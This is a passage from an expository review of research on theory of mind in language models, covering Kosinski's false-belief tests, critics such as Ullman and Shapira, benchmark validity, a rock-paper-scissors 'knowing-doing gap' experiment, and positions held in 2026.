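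Kosinski also thinks a superficial pattern is unlikely to give the right answers to all eight stories in a task, as GPT-4 usually did. In the first version of the paper, he tested whether the words alone, regardless of order, were enough to produce the right answers. He shuffled the words of the popcorn story 10,000 times, and davinci-003 got all three answers right only about 3% of the time. This shows that word order mattered, but a model that had learned the usual plot would also need the words in order.

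Kosinski also reports a correlation of 0.98 between the models' scores on the contents and transfer tasks, and takes this as a sign that both depend on one ability. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because most of the 11 models solved no tasks of either kind, while GPT-4 did well on both. Any skill that improved from one generation of models to the next, such as general reading comprehension, could therefore produce a high correlation.

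The rest of Kosinski's case is a philosophical reply to John Searle's Chinese Room argument. Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese but follows written instructions to produce replies to Chinese messages that look fluent. The person understands none of the replies, and Searle concludes that a computer doesn't understand language either. Kosinski agrees that the person doesn't understand Chinese but compares him to a single neuron. If each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain were replaced by a tiny room whose operator copied the neuron's behaviour exactly, Kosinski thinks the brain would still understand Chinese, even though none of the operators did. On this view, theory of mind must appear somewhere between one such room and a whole brain.

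If he is right, we can't deny that models have theory of mind just because they consist of simple parts. But the argument gives no reason to think GPT-4 in particular has developed far enough to have it, so the case for that still depends on the test results.

### White swans and regattas

Sceptics in 2023 had different suspicions. Gilson reports that Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis suggested GPT "may have memorized the answer[s]" from articles about the tests, and that the psychologist Alison Gopnik called for more careful testing. Ullman suspected that models were using shortcuts that also work on new stories with a familiar plot, as did Shapira and colleagues. Kosinski had written new stories, which is a reasonable answer to Marcus and Davis but not to the suspicion about shortcuts.

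In 2022, Sap and his colleagues wrote that GPT-3 lacked theory of mind. In the 2023 paper, he, Shapira and their co-authors wrote that models had some ability, but that it was not robust. By then the models included GPT-4, which did so well on some tests that denying any ability would have been implausible.

Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures don't prove a model can't solve any tasks or show how many it can solve. This is a good reply to the claim that models never succeed, but Ullman argued that the failures reveal how a model gets its successes. Davinci-003's score fell when Kosinski added controls, which supports Ullman's argument. Kosinski credits critics such as Ullman with helping to improve his method.

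He also compared the transparent containers to an intelligence-test question that poor children failed because they didn't know the word "regatta". *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, raises the similar objection that a model trained only on language has never seen a transparent bag. This objection is weaker for models also trained on images.

### Adult-level scores and harder tests

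Claims for theory of mind in language models also grew stronger. Microsoft researchers wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 had a very advanced level of theory of mind. In 2024, Strachan and colleagues and, separately, Street and colleagues compared models with adults who had answered the same questions, rather than with children's scores from older research. Both groups found that GPT-4 matched or beat adults on several tests. Street and colleagues published their paper in a journal in January 2026, but the claim in its title, that language models achieve adult performance, refers to models from 2023 and earlier.

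Meanwhile, other researchers were making the tests harder. In a survey of benchmarks, Ruirui Chen, Weifeng Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe how the tests moved from first-order to fourth-order beliefs, from short stories to conversations, and from beliefs alone to desires, emotions and intentions. A newer model that scores low on one of these benchmarks therefore isn't necessarily worse than an older model that passed the Sally-Anne test.

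Soubki and Rambow (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, asked why models' results ranged from near zero to near human. Almost all of the 16 studies they surveyed had checked their questions for problems that a person would notice, but fewer than half had checked for patterns that only a machine might exploit. None of the studies that made the second check found that models outperformed people. Soubki and Rambow conclude that the tests on which models do well are easier, probably because they contain such patterns.

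This fits what both Ullman and Shapira and colleagues suspected, but it is based on fewer than eight studies, which may differ in other ways. For example, testers who discard every question a simple program can answer may also discard easy but valid questions.

### Predicting "rock" without playing "paper"

Another criticism applies even if models can predict what people will do. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most benchmarks are "broken" because they measure only what they call *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict another's behaviour. They think benchmarks should measure *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that behaviour. Testers usually assume that a person who can predict someone's behaviour will also use the prediction, but this may not be true of a model.

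Their simplest experiment used 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The researchers asked the models to predict the opponent's moves, and also had them play. They measured the quality of the play by its regret:

regret per round = average reward of the best possible play − average reward the model earned.

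Always choosing the winning move would give a regret of 0, and choosing at random would give about 1. The researchers also calculated the regret the model would have had if it had always played the winning reply to its own prediction.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had used them | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 (70B), chat version | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
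| Falcon (40B) | 96.2% | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral (8x7B) | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 2 predicted nearly all of its opponent's moves in rock-paper-scissors but played little better than chance. Choosing the three moves equally often is a sensible defence against an unknown opponent, since nobody can exploit it, but it makes no sense against one that has played "rock" 50 times in a row.

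The experiment is good evidence that these models' predictions did not guide their choices, but its relevance to theory of mind is less clear. To predict the next move, a model only had to repeat the last one, and the simple learning program did this by counting past moves. Choosing the right reply doesn't require thinking about the opponent's beliefs or desires either.

Riemer and colleagues would not see this as a problem, because they use "theory of mind" to describe behaviour. They argue that a player with an explicit model of its opponent and one without can behave identically, so it doesn't matter in practice which kind a language model is.

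The models in the table are from 2023. In later experiments by other researchers, GPT-5 outplayed people at rock-paper-scissors, and it was better at giving characters particular beliefs than at answering questions about them. *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes a "knowing-doing gap" as a general weakness of language models. Many models may still have this gap, but the results for Llama 2 can't show that they do.

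In *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), again including Sap, propose changing the definition further, so that theory of mind is judged through interactions with users and takes their needs and preferences into account. A model could do badly by this standard without casting doubt on Kosinski's results, because predicting where John will look for his cat is a different task from noticing what a user wants.

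### Matching answers or asking how models reach them

In 2025, Hu and colleagues used their distinction between matching people's answers and matching people's computations to assess the published claims. They found that most of the positive evidence concerned whether models' answers match people's. Most of the negative evidence came from researchers asking whether models reach those answers the way people do. Both sides can be right, because GPT-4 can match people on the standard stories and still use a method that fails when the container is transparent.

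This explains the dispute between Kosinski and Ullman well, since they mostly agreed about which stories GPT-3.5 passed, but it explains other disputes less well. Sap and colleagues found that GPT-3 gave wrong answers, and Riemer and colleagues criticise models' behaviour while saying that the underlying method doesn't matter. Hu and colleagues count as positive evidence a 2023 study by Jamali and colleagues, which found information about true and false beliefs in models' internal activity. If people pass an altered story that a model fails, its answers also differ from theirs.

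Hu and colleagues compare current research to "a game of Whac-a-Model with changing hammers", because new models keep appearing and researchers keep giving them new, unrelated tests. They expect the answer to whether language models have theory of mind to change with each new model, because researchers keep changing what they mean by "language model" and "theory of mind".

Some researchers recommend testing open models, which stay the same once they are released, because a company can train a model on published failures without changing the model's name. But this leaves out many of the strongest models.

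Because scores rose so suddenly, Pang and colleagues suspect that developers have trained newer models specifically on theory-of-mind tasks. But strict scoring like Kosinski's can make a gradual improvement on individual stories look sudden.

Pang and colleagues suggest testing their suspicion with similar stories, such as ones with transparent containers, in which a model trained on such tasks should wrongly infer false beliefs. Even the reasoning models of 2025 often made this mistake. But a model could also learn it from ordinary fiction, which Shapira and colleagues think favours surprises, so the mistake doesn't reveal its own source. Pang and colleagues say it "may be premature" to attribute theory of mind to models before researchers have ruled out simpler explanations, though they don't deny that models could have it.

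### Positions in 2026

By 2026, newer models were doing better on some unchanged tests. On FANToM, for example, o1-preview did clearly better than GPT-4 had in 2023. Progress on the altered stories was less even, and nearly every model that de Haan and colleagues tried still failed when "on" replaced "in". Researchers' disagreement was shifting from whether models could pass the classic stories to what the successes meant.

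Sohail and colleagues see clear signs of mentalizing in how GPT-5 plays games, because its play seems to take into account what the opponent expects. Their claim is about strategic behaviour, and it could be true even if GPT-5 has no single theory of mind that it applies everywhere.

Muchovej and colleagues do require this, and conclude that the social skill of language models does not come from "an abstract or consistent" theory of mind. They allow that GPT-4o "may have a coherent ToM" in the sense that its predictions about Jason and the fruit fitted a sensible set of rules. They also considered whether it might have many narrow theories, one for each kind of situation, but its predictions and inferences did not fit together well enough even within a single situation.

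In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin and colleagues conclude that general-purpose mechanisms, which also handle old photographs and Python lists, contribute substantially to models' success on false-belief stories. They leave open whether models also have mechanisms specific to beliefs.

These three positions are compatible because they concern different models and set different requirements for theory of mind. The first requires a model to play as if its opponent had expectations, the second to apply one theory across situations, and the third to have internal mechanisms that work only on beliefs. GPT-5 could meet the first requirement and fail the other two.
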